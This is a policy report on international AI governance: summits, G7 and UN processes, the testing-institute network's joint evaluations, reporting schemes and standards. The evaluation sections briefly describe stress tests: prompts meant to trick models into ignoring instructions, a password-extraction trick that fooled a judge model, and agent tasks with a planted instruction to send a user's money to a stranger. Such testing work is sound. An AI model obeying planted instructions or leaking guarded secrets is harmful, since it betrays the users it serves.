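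JD Vance, the US vice-president, had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. The British government complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Some commentators suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the British government denied.

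The refusals had little practical effect, because the Paris statement committed its signatories to almost nothing that an outsider could check. The more important omission was that no government published a list of who had delivered the company frameworks and the ministers' shared thresholds, which were due by the summit. Britain's testing institute had compared the common elements of the frameworks without scoring them, and campaigners did the listing and scoring instead. G20 leaders, by contrast, reported publicly on their own promises at the London summit of 2009.

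The host government's priorities led to Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest that France and its partners launched with an initial $400 million. It may do good work, but it isn't a safety measure.

### New Delhi

India's summit in February 2026 drew far more people and governments than its predecessors. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports 88 endorsements of the summit's declaration, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* reports 91, after late supporters joined. The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed it.

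The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (February 18, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". In six places the governments only "take note" of something, such as a charter on wider access to computing resources or a playbook on training workers. The section on security contains one product that might be relevant to safety, the Trusted AI Commons, which is a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices. If people use it, it could help developers in countries that have no testing institute, but the declaration does not make anyone responsible for keeping it up to date.

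AI companies made two voluntary commitments alongside it. One was to publish anonymous data on how people use AI. The other, described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, was to help build tests of how well AI systems work in under-represented languages and cultures. Such tests matter for safety too, because a filter trained mostly on English may miss a dangerous request in another language. Neither commitment has a threshold or a deadline.

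The Indian hosts had good reasons to change the subject. Many governments with no frontier AI companies care more about access to the technology than about restraining developers in California, and they would lose interest in a summit series that ignored them. The summit produced the broadest but least specific agreement in the series.

The summit series has a more secure future than it did. Shortly before the Paris summit, GovAI's *The AI Summit Series* noted that there were no public plans for the series after Paris. Geneva will host the next summit in 2027, according to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*, and *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments have announced hosts through 2028. The London Process on cyberspace, by contrast, ended partly because no government was due to host its next meeting.

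### Évian and the UN dialogue

Other meetings now compete for leaders' attention. The G7 met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026, and its leaders had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders adopted nine declarations. The main one on AI dealt with children's safety online and included commitments on AI-generated abuse material and age-appropriate chatbots. The leaders also discussed sharing information on incidents, but their texts did not mention the reporting scheme for AI developers that their own ministers had updated in May. Mistral attended the lunch sixteen months after missing the Seoul deadline. If host governments do not mention broken promises when they invite companies, companies will not expect consequences for breaking them.

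The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with all 193 member states invited. It received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps to explain the New Delhi declaration, which governments wrote. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and growth.

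A new scientific panel presented its preliminary report to the Global Dialogue. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and Bengio chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel covers much of the same ground as the International AI Safety Report, but has wider membership and a UN mandate. Bengio leads both, which should limit contradictions between them, but governments may question the need for two.

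The panel has a mandate for three years, but the Dialogue is due to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Meanwhile, China is building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to set it up. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw few clear commitments in the agreement.

### Whether to shrink the summits or repair them

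Applying the four questions to the main products of the summit series gives an uneven record:

| Product | Specific? | Put into practice? | Lasting? | Changed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing (Bletchley) | Partly; no dates | Partly, by voluntary agreement | Yes, through changes of government in Britain and the US | Probably, since more governments now test models |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes, two full editions | Yes, but without US backing | Some signs in California and China |
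| Company frameworks (Seoul) | Yes on publication, no on most thresholds | 12 of 20 signatories by March 2025 | Publication yes, and now partly law | Yes on publication |
| Company promise to stop (Seoul) | Partly | Hard to verify | Four leading companies have weakened similar pledges | Little public evidence |
| Ministers' shared thresholds (Seoul) | Partly; due by Paris | No | No | No |
| Paris statement | No | Little to check | Not yet tested | None visible |
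| New Delhi declaration | No | Too early to say | Not yet tested | None visible |

Chatham House's case that summits have grown too crowded fits the lower rows of the table. The precise products date from 2023 and 2024, when about 30 governments took part, and the vaguest text has about 90 endorsements. But other things changed too. A new American administration that wanted fewer rules took office three weeks before Paris, and the later hosts had different aims from Sunak's. A meeting of ten governments in February 2025 would have run into the same American objections. The ministers' promise on thresholds also went unfulfilled, even though it came from a fairly small group without China.

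Chatham House cites the International AI Safety Report as an example of the scientist-led work it prefers, and the report supports the view that experts can produce something useful while governments quarrel. But a summit commissioned the report, and its loss of American backing shows that scientific authorship does not keep politics out. Chatham House doesn't want to abolish the summits, and it names Switzerland, the next host, among the countries that could champion the work of smaller groups.

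Velasco and colleagues defended the series in January 2025, after only its first two summits, which had the best results. They argued that no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable systems, and that regular meetings kept pressure on governments and companies. They had some stake in the series. Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI, and two of the authors worked at Google DeepMind, which stood to gain a seat under their proposals. They also proposed considerable changes. One track would bring together the countries and companies most involved in advanced AI to deal with its risks, and another would let a broader group discuss its benefits. A small permanent staff would work alongside each host's team, and the past, present and next hosts would plan together. Ministers and technical experts would meet between summits to review progress.

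So both camps want a small group to do the detailed work, and they disagree mainly about whether that group should be part of the summit. Defenders of the summits can point to the company frameworks. A few firms and two host governments produced them, but the firms had a deadline because a summit was coming. A technical meeting also helped. In November 2024, Britain's testing institute gathered companies and researchers near San Francisco to discuss the frameworks, and most of the new ones appeared within three months.

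A permanent secretariat would have made a modest difference. It could have published the list of companies that missed the Paris deadline, kept asking Mistral and Zhipu for their frameworks, and recorded changes to pledges, which outsiders now have to reconstruct by comparing versions. But it could not have made Anthropic keep its promise to stop while competitors carried on. The Financial Stability Board's monitoring did not make the United States adopt the last part of Basel III either.

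Two tracks would keep other topics from crowding safety off the agenda, provided that the leading AI countries wanted to discuss safety, which the United States did not in 2025. It has since agreed with China to talk about AI risks, so a narrow track may have a better chance in Geneva than it would have had in Paris. Admitting countries by their AI capabilities would also bring in China, which has joined the broad declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but neither of the narrower government agreements on testing and thresholds.

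In July 2026, eighteen months after their first memo, Velasco and colleagues found that the summit series still relied on informal arrangements, agendas set by each host and an improvised secretariat. They renewed their proposals for two tracks, a more durable secretariat and technical meetings. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, has promised to track what governments and companies agreed to at all four summits and how far they have carried it out.

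## What AI testing institutes, reporting schemes and standards committees have produced

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders who signed the main declaration also signed an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. In it, they declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network of the public bodies that study AI safety. The network's work "may include" sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and writing tests together. The annex set no deadlines, but the network met six months later.

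### The Network's first aims and its new name

Germany and Italy signed at Seoul but were not among the network's ten founding members. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the American government announced in September that Kenya, which had not signed, would take the last place. The founding members met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair.

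The members chose three subjects: the risks of AI-generated images and other synthetic content, the testing of models, and risk assessment. A fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce lists more than $11 million that governments and foundations promised for research on synthetic content. About a third of it was to come from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year. The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six properties, including transparency and reproducibility.

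In December 2025 the Network met in San Diego and took its present name, which drops the word "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). The UK government's official announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, uses the word only when giving the old name. The Network's original *Mission Statement* promised a common technical understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". The new aim is to agree on ways to measure what advanced AI can do.

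The change went beyond wording, as the Network's stated aims no longer include synthetic content, incidents or ways of reducing risk. Risk assessment has also become less of a priority. Early in 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which the members agreed, such as setting clear objectives and reporting methods openly. One question it left open was whether evaluators should use a "risk model", an account of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real harm, without which it is hard to judge danger from a test score.

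The Network's narrower aim probably helped to keep the United States in it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the American standards agency's testing centre takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The centre hosted the San Diego meeting, although it had not taken part in the Network's largest joint test earlier that year. The Network gave up part of its subject and has so far survived a change of government in the United States, its most important member, while the International AI Safety Report, which kept its subject, lost American backing.

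### One model, three laboratories

The Network's main product has been a series of joint tests. For the first, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They deliberately used easy public tests, because they wanted to learn whether three laboratories would get the same answer. One test consisted of school mathematics problems. Another asked questions about a passage of text, some of which the passage could not answer, to see whether the model would make something up. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published these scores, in per cent:

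| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading with unanswerable questions | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On mathematics, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Singapore's score was still more than six points below that of the United States. The teams exchanged code, read one another's records of the model's answers, and traced the differences to their limits on answer length and to the program that extracted the final number. A model could solve a problem correctly and get no credit because the limit cut it off before it gave the number, or because the program searched for the number in the wrong place.

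The gap in the reading test had another cause. The American team had refined its instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. Both approaches are reasonable, since the British score is closer to what a casual user would see and the American score is closer to what the model can do for a user who puts in more effort.

These differences in scores matter for any agreement on thresholds. If governments agreed to hold back any model that scored 80 or more on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the three institutes got the scores in the last row, the United States would hold the model back while Britain and Singapore would allow its release. All three would have kept the agreement. The ministers who promised shared thresholds at Seoul would first have needed a shared way of measuring, which the three institutes lacked even for school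 mathematics until they compared their code.

### When another model marks the answers

Thousands of written answers are expensive for people to mark, so evaluators often use a second language model as a "judge". The second joint exercise, in February 2025, examined how far evaluators can trust that judge. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English so that the exercise covered ten languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts were requests for help with violent crime, other crime, or breaches of privacy or copyright, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran them on two models whose weights anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the answers, and then native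 speakers at the institutes marked them too.

Human markers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick the models. The judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of Telugu answers and 10.6 per cent of Mandarin answers.

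The Japanese institute's detailed figures show why a modest rate of disagreement can be serious. It compared human and machine marks for 400 answers from each model to one set of prompts:

| Answers in Japanese | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Of these, passed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable to people but failed by the judge | 0 | 0 |

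The judge agreed with people on whether an answer was acceptable in 90 per cent of cases for the first model and 95 per cent for the second. But it accepted 59 of the 111 answers that people found unacceptable, and it never rejected one that they accepted. Relying on it would have put the first model's failure rate at 10 per cent, when people put it at 20 per cent.

This usually happened because a model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. In a French example, a tester told the model not to reveal the password "Delta012" and then asked for it at the end of a list of general-knowledge questions. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge ruled that the model had kept the secret.

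The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because the human markers could see which model had written each answer and what the judge had decided, which may have swayed them. They also had trouble deciding what counted as harm. One prompt asked for help getting around the copyright on T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which the Canadian markers pointed out had expired in Canada in 2016.

A smaller part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks, which Japan and South Korea translated. The teams had learned from the first exercise to agree on prompts and settings before starting, which saved time on the analysis, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

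### Testing agents

The third exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task. In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, Australia's industry department dates the exercise's publication to 17 July 2025. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Singapore led one half, which had 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks of sensitive information. Members translated these 158 tasks from English into eight other languages.

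Some tasks were openly malicious, such as a request to find a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind contained a hidden risk, such as a request to post the messages in a file when one of them included a password. All the tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

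The agents did badly in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The larger of the two models passed 57 per cent of the tasks in its best language and the smaller one 35 per cent. The best results in the earlier exercise, on conversation, were about 99 per cent, but the models and subjects differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. Failure did not always mean harm, since an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request. Automatic marking was less reliable for agents than for conversation, as the two judge models disagreed with the human markers 23 and 28 per cent of the time. It was again usually too lenient.

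In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on 119 hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), led to almost no extra successes. Repeating each task mattered more. On one set of 79 tasks, each attempted ten times, one model had a mix of successes and failures on 45 tasks and the other on 39. The result of running each task only once would therefore depend partly on luck.

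The Network published both its full report and a summary, so readers can see that they differ on one result. In the full report, Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse as the testers made its output more random, but UK AISI's summary attributes this result to Model F. The summary probably swapped the labels, because the full report also gives a technical reason why Model F held steady.

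### Who runs the tests

The joint exercises should also help smaller institutes learn to test models themselves. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of all three exercises to see what each member had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU did so in the third. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three.

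Kenya's role grew between exercises. It marked Kiswahili answers in the second and wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the third, but the British and Singaporean leads ran the tests, using their own scoring methods. Automatic marking in the third exercise was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues conclude that members should have direct access to models and lead at least part of an exercise. They could not tell from the documents whether Kenya and Canada had wanted to run models but been unable to. Canada is a rich country, so poverty does not fully explain why the two did not run them. By November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published exercise later than July 2025.

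The joint exercises have also avoided the unreleased models that worry governments most. The first two used models that anyone could download. Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that this is hard to change. If the British or American institute shared results from an unreleased model, a leak could help competitors or criminals, and the companies, which cooperate largely by choice, might stop giving access. The paper recommends keeping such results out of the Network by default and sharing them, if at all, with particular allies.

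The same paper names things the institutes could share at little risk, including a definition of an AI incident. The United States and China still lack such a definition for their emergency channel, and the Seoul leaders had put incident monitoring on their list. Defining an incident would be a modest technical task, well suited to a group of testing institutes.

### What the July 2026 guide asks of an evaluator

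The guide the Network published in July 2026 is its first attempt to turn these lessons into instructions. It is written for third-party evaluators, the outside firms and organisations that test models for a company or a government. It advises them to first write down why they are testing and exactly what ability they want to measure, then choose public tests that measure it. A test is no use for comparing models if they all score close to full marks.

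The next step is what evaluators call elicitation, which means adjusting the instructions and settings until the model shows what it can do. Elicitation caused the nine-point gap between the British and American reading scores. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions on the same questions may end up with instructions that suit only those questions, so NAAIMES recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets.

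With a test of 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to get a feel for the model, 146 to improve the instructions and 50, which nobody looks at until the end, for the reported score. That score is unbiased but imprecise. If the model gets 40 of the 50 right, it scores 80 per cent, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. With 500 final questions, the margin would be about 3.5 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more, but it does not set a minimum.

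Under the remaining instructions, evaluators should try a few questions before paying for a full run, repeat each question, report the uncertainty, and keep complete records of the model's answers and the judge's marks. They should look for signs that the model cheated, for example by searching the internet for answers, or noticed it was being tested. They should also compare their scores with the developer's, since a cloud provider may be running a degraded copy of the model.

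An auditor with the records could check whether evaluators followed much of this advice, such as whether the question sets overlapped or whether the evaluator reported the settings. Other parts leave the important decision to the evaluator. The Network advises having people check a sample of the judge's marks, but it does not say how much disagreement is too much. An evaluator who follows this advice could find, as the Japanese institute did, that the judge misses half the bad answers, and still use that judge.

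The guide covers automatic tests of a model's abilities, which can show, for example, whether a model can write software to attack a power station. It does not cover tests of safeguards, which show whether the model will refuse such a request and how easily a user can persuade it to comply. It also omits tests of what a model working as an agent does with real tools over several hours, and tests of propensity, which show how likely a model is to do something harmful without being asked. The guide does not address how to interpret the results either, which is what a government deciding on a release most needs to know.

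Most of the evidence the Network had collected itself was on two of the omitted subjects, safeguards and agents. Its second exercise was largely about safeguards, and its third was about agents. The members may have reasonably judged that the methods for testing both were too unsettled for a common text, and for agents they refer readers to other guidance, including NIST's. Ten governments could also probably agree more easily on how to measure a model's abilities than on how it ought to behave, but the public documents do not show which reason decided the matter. After the Seoul meeting in July, the members promised to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on one of the other open questions. Canada's covers how much evaluators should reveal about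 their methods when the details could help someone misuse a model.

It is too early to know whether the guide will change how evaluators work. They have had it for four months, are not required to follow it, and need not tell anyone if they do. There is clearer evidence that industry has noticed the exercises. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, linked to the multilingual results in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, a brief on testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers. The link shows that the companies' experts know of the work, but not that any company has changed its tests.

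The guide could gain some force through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, as NAAIMES points out, requires companies to show that their tests are valid and that others can reproduce them. The code came out a year before the guide and so does not mention it, but an evaluator who followed the guide would have much of the evidence the code requires.

### The Hiroshima reporting form

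In 2023, G7 officials and ministers prepared a code of conduct for AI developers. Its eleven actions include identifying risks throughout a model's life, publishing the model's limitations and investing in security. As with many summit texts, a company could endorse all eleven without showing anyone what it had done. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to follow up.

The OECD tested a questionnaire with companies in 2024 and opened the final version in February 2025. It has seven headings, under which companies describe matters such as how they identify and manage risks, what they publish, who is responsible inside the firm and how they label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers online. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Japanese firms such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Japanese firms probably took part in such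 numbers because the process began under Japan's presidency of the G7.

The OECD's review of these twenty reports, published in September 2025, found that large technology companies used more elaborate methods, such as teams that attack a model to find its weaknesses, while smaller firms mostly adapted ordinary risk management. Few organisations beyond the largest had tools for marking AI-generated content. Readers can compare companies under the same headings in these reports, which was hard with the safety frameworks that companies wrote after the Seoul summit.

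But companies describe their own practices in free text, and the scheme has no auditor. A company can answer "we test for dangerous capabilities before release" whether it spends a day or three months on testing. Unlike the Basel Committee, which grades countries, the scheme does not grade companies. The twenty companies that volunteered are also likely to be among the more careful, so their reports cannot show what other companies do.

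The G7's digital ministers updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts at Évian a month later did not mention it. Officials had kept the work going through three G7 presidencies, which suggests that it does not depend on leaders' attention. But public pressure is the only way to enforce the scheme, and a leader at the Évian lunch with AI companies could easily have asked the executives whether their companies had reported.

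### Standards, and how they become law

Formal standards are the work of these AI bodies that most resembles the rules written by engineers and bank supervisors. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that firms do not know which to follow.

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which a joint committee of two international standards organisations published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to manage its use of AI by adopting a policy, giving named people responsibility, assessing the risks of its systems and their effects on people, keeping records, and auditing itself. An outside auditor can then check compliance and issue a certificate. Amazon's cloud business obtained one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025.

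The standard is specific, companies use it, and, unlike the Hiroshima reports, it is checked by someone other than the company. However, the auditor checks how the company is managed, and the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Two companies could both hold the certificate even if one had decided that a model that helps amateurs make a virus is too risky to release and the other had decided that it is not, provided both had followed and recorded their procedures. Large firms with compliance departments may also have had most of the procedures already, in which case the certificate has changed little.

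The EU wanted standards with more substance and legal effect. Its AI Act sets broad requirements on data quality, accuracy, human oversight and other matters for companies that sell "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies to fill in the details on ten subjects, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work.

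The committee drafts a European standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks it against the Act and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a company that follows the standard meets the requirement it covers. A firm selling recruitment software could still test its product's accuracy in some other way, but it would have to prove to the authorities that its method was good enough. Most firms will follow the standard because that is easier, so it becomes close to compulsory in practice although it is formally voluntary. The IETF cannot achieve this for its routing rules.

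JTC 21 missed its deadline of the end of April 2025. Its first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so that October, and the first approval of a finished standard came only in 2026. The subject explains some of the delay. An engineer can specify the format of a signed address record, but it is much harder to specify how accurate recruitment software must be for every group of applicants, or when a human supervisor has enough control. These are partly political choices that legislators left to a technical committee that works by consensus.

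The duties on high-risk systems were to apply from August 2026, but companies complained that they could not prepare without the delayed standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them until the standards and other guidance were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for most of these systems. The standards also do little about the most capable general-purpose models, for which the EU relies on the code of practice. Independent experts finished the code in July 2025, about two months late.

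### The partnership that moved into the OECD

Expert groups can fail even when governments create them for a clear purpose. In June 2020 fourteen countries and the EU launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which Canada and France had proposed to the G7. Its experts, nominated mostly by governments, sat in working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation. The OECD provided the secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the projects. Membership had roughly doubled by the end of 2023. In July 2024 the members merged the Partnership with the OECD's work on AI, and it kept its name but was no longer a separate organisation.

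The most likely explanation is the Partnership's design. Its experts largely chose their own projects and produced reports and recommendations, and no government or regulator had agreed in advance to act on them. Basel supervisors enforce the texts they agree on, and router engineers build what their standards describe, but a professor on the Partnership's working group on the future of work had no similar way to put its recommendations into practice. The Partnership also overlapped with the OECD from the start. Members had to subscribe to the OECD's principles on AI, and the OECD had its own expert groups studying many of the same questions, so governments were paying for two sets of advice.

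The Partnership did some useful work. In 2023 members of one of its projects argued that a company should release a text generator only with a reliable tool for detecting its output. The AI Act later required providers to mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it, though lawmakers had other sources for the idea. The Montreal centre is still operating, and Faveri and colleagues wrote their report there with money from Google's charitable arm. Although the Partnership was low-profile, expert and long-lived by the standards of AI policy, it left almost nothing that anyone could check or enforce.

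### Financial bodies and the four questions

The financial bodies have a much better record of making rules, but they have so far been cautious about AI. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board published a study of how authorities could monitor banks' use of AI, particularly their dependence on a few suppliers of models and computing power, and suggested indicators that authorities might collect. That autumn the G7's Cyber Expert Group, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, issued a statement on AI and cyber security and said it was not setting regulatory expectations. These papers may lead to rules later, but they contain no requirements that supervisors could enforce on banks.

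The table's answers about changed behaviour are the least certain, because most of these products are under three years old and nobody has measured what companies would have done without them.

| Product | Specific? | Put into practice? | Lasting? | Changed behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by the Network | Yes, with published settings and scores | Yes, three times; none published since July 2025 | Survived changes of government, with narrower aims | Yes among the institutes, which now agree on settings first; unknown among developers |
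| The Network's guide | Partly; no minimum number of questions or limit on judges' errors | Too early to say | Not yet tested | Too early to say |
| Hiroshima reporting form | Yes on headings, no on the quality of answers | Yes, by 20 organisations in the first round | Three G7 presidencies so far | Some added openness; no evidence on safety practice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes on management, no on how safe a model must be | Yes, with outside audits | Not yet tested | Probably a little |
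| JTC 21 standards | More so than the AI Act they support | First approval in 2026 | Not yet tested | Not yet, though the wait for them led to a proposal to delay the law |
| Global Partnership's reports | Rarely | No body had to act on them | Absorbed by the OECD after four years | Little that anyone can trace |
| Financial bodies' papers on AI | No | Nothing to carry out | Not yet tested | None visible |

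## Why some venues produce lasting measures and others do not

The Basel Committee and the Global Partnership on AI both worked with little publicity, but the Committee's rules now govern banks in most large economies, while the Partnership left mostly reports. Working quietly is therefore not enough to produce lasting measures. Summits can also be effective, since the G20 leaders' promise on derivatives changed how banks trade. Political scientists and lawyers have offered several other explanations, and the G20's history suggests one more.

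### Whether anyone gains by cheating

Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) distinguishes two situations in which governments do better by deciding together. In one, they want to avoid making incompatible choices, and in the other, each wants the others to follow a rule that it breaks itself.

Suppose two networks have to choose a format for the data they exchange:

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
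|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination game. Once both networks use format 1, a network that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 3 to 0, because it can no longer exchange data with the other. Stein calls agreements like this self-enforcing, meaning that whoever departs from one loses immediately, without anyone having to retaliate.

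Now suppose two countries have agreed on a strict rule for bank capital:

| | B keeps the rule | B relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A relaxes it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the rule, A gets 5 by relaxing it and 3 by keeping it. If B relaxes the rule, A gets 1 by relaxing it too and 0 by keeping it. A does better by relaxing the rule whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore relax it and get 1, though they would each have gotten 3 if both had kept it.

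Repeating the choice can make the agreement hold. Suppose the two countries face the same choice every year, and each will abandon the rule for good once it sees the other cheat. A cheater gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. If a government values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, keeping the rule is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which means *d* must be at least 0.5. If the other side takes an extra year to notice, the cheater collects 5 twice, and *d* must be at least about 0.71. Slow detection can therefore cause the failure of an agreement that both sides want, and Stein argues that agreements of this kind need ways to detect cheating and ensure compliance.

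Basic internet protocols are close to the coordination game, which is why the IETF can manage without inspectors. AI test methods mostly are too. When the American, British and Singaporean institutes got different scores from the same model, each had a reason to align its settings with the others', because scores that can't be compared are of little use. This changes once a score decides whether a company may release its model, since the developer then gains from a lenient method.

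Regulating bank capital is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and so is restraint in AI development. When Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, it gave much the same reason as the one in the table. Defection is also slow to detect, because a competitor can train a model for months before outsiders hear of it.

The cases fit this explanation fairly well. The police contact points for computer crime have lasted almost thirty years, and each country that answers a call will want the same favour later. The pledges to stop weakened within a few years. Coordination can also fail in its own way. If both networks already use format 2 (the lower right-hand cell of the first table), neither gains by switching alone, even though both would be better off with format 1. BGPsec, the signed routing system that hardly anyone uses, is probably stuck in this way. Filtering out false routes is closer to the prisoner's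 dilemma.

The two problems are harder to separate than the two tables suggest. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that governments nearly always face both. They first have to agree on one of many possible texts, usually while disagreeing about which is best, and then have to worry about cheating on it. He also found that when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, a rule is easier to enforce because threats of retaliation carry more weight. But the terms will also last longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. A clause worth 1 a year to a country is worth 5 over five years and 30 over thirty.

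That helps explain why the UN's new permanent forum on cyber security spent its first meetings arguing about who would lead its groups. It also means that some cooperation on AI failed at an earlier stage than it seems to have. At Seoul, ministers promised shared thresholds for dangerous models but never agreed on them, so there were no thresholds to violate.

The Basel III rules of 2010 are harder to explain. Most members adopted them, even though the rules raised capital requirements and nobody could punish a country that ignored them.

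### How much a measure asked for

Downs and colleagues would say that rules like these hold when governments already want most of what the rules require. They tested the idea on arms treaties as well as in a model of tariffs. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let both sides add missiles on submarines. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both treaties closely matched what the two countries were planning anyway.

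A precisely drafted agreement can still require little change, as the first version of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows. Most of the reduction in emissions came before governments ratified it, and Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that it mainly recorded cuts that polluters were ready to make. Governments later tightened the protocol.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was the opposite case. Arms control specialists regard it as the most ambitious agreement of its kind, and it had the most violations. It let the United States convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the two American carriers were closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent over its announced size.

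Trade is the best example of governments deepening an agreement and strengthening its enforcement together. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When members cut trade barriers further in the 1990s, they founded the World Trade Organization and made rulings take effect unless every member objected. Enforcement weakened after the United States blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019.

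By this reasoning, the New Delhi declaration on AI may well get an excellent compliance score, because it contains hardly any commitments that a signatory could break.

Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War appear to contradict this argument, because they required real cuts and had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the treaties may have asked for less than they seem to. The same reply works for Basel III, because after 2008 many governments would have raised capital requirements without it. The reply may be right in both cases, but if we explain every demanding agreement that holds this way, no evidence could count against the theory.

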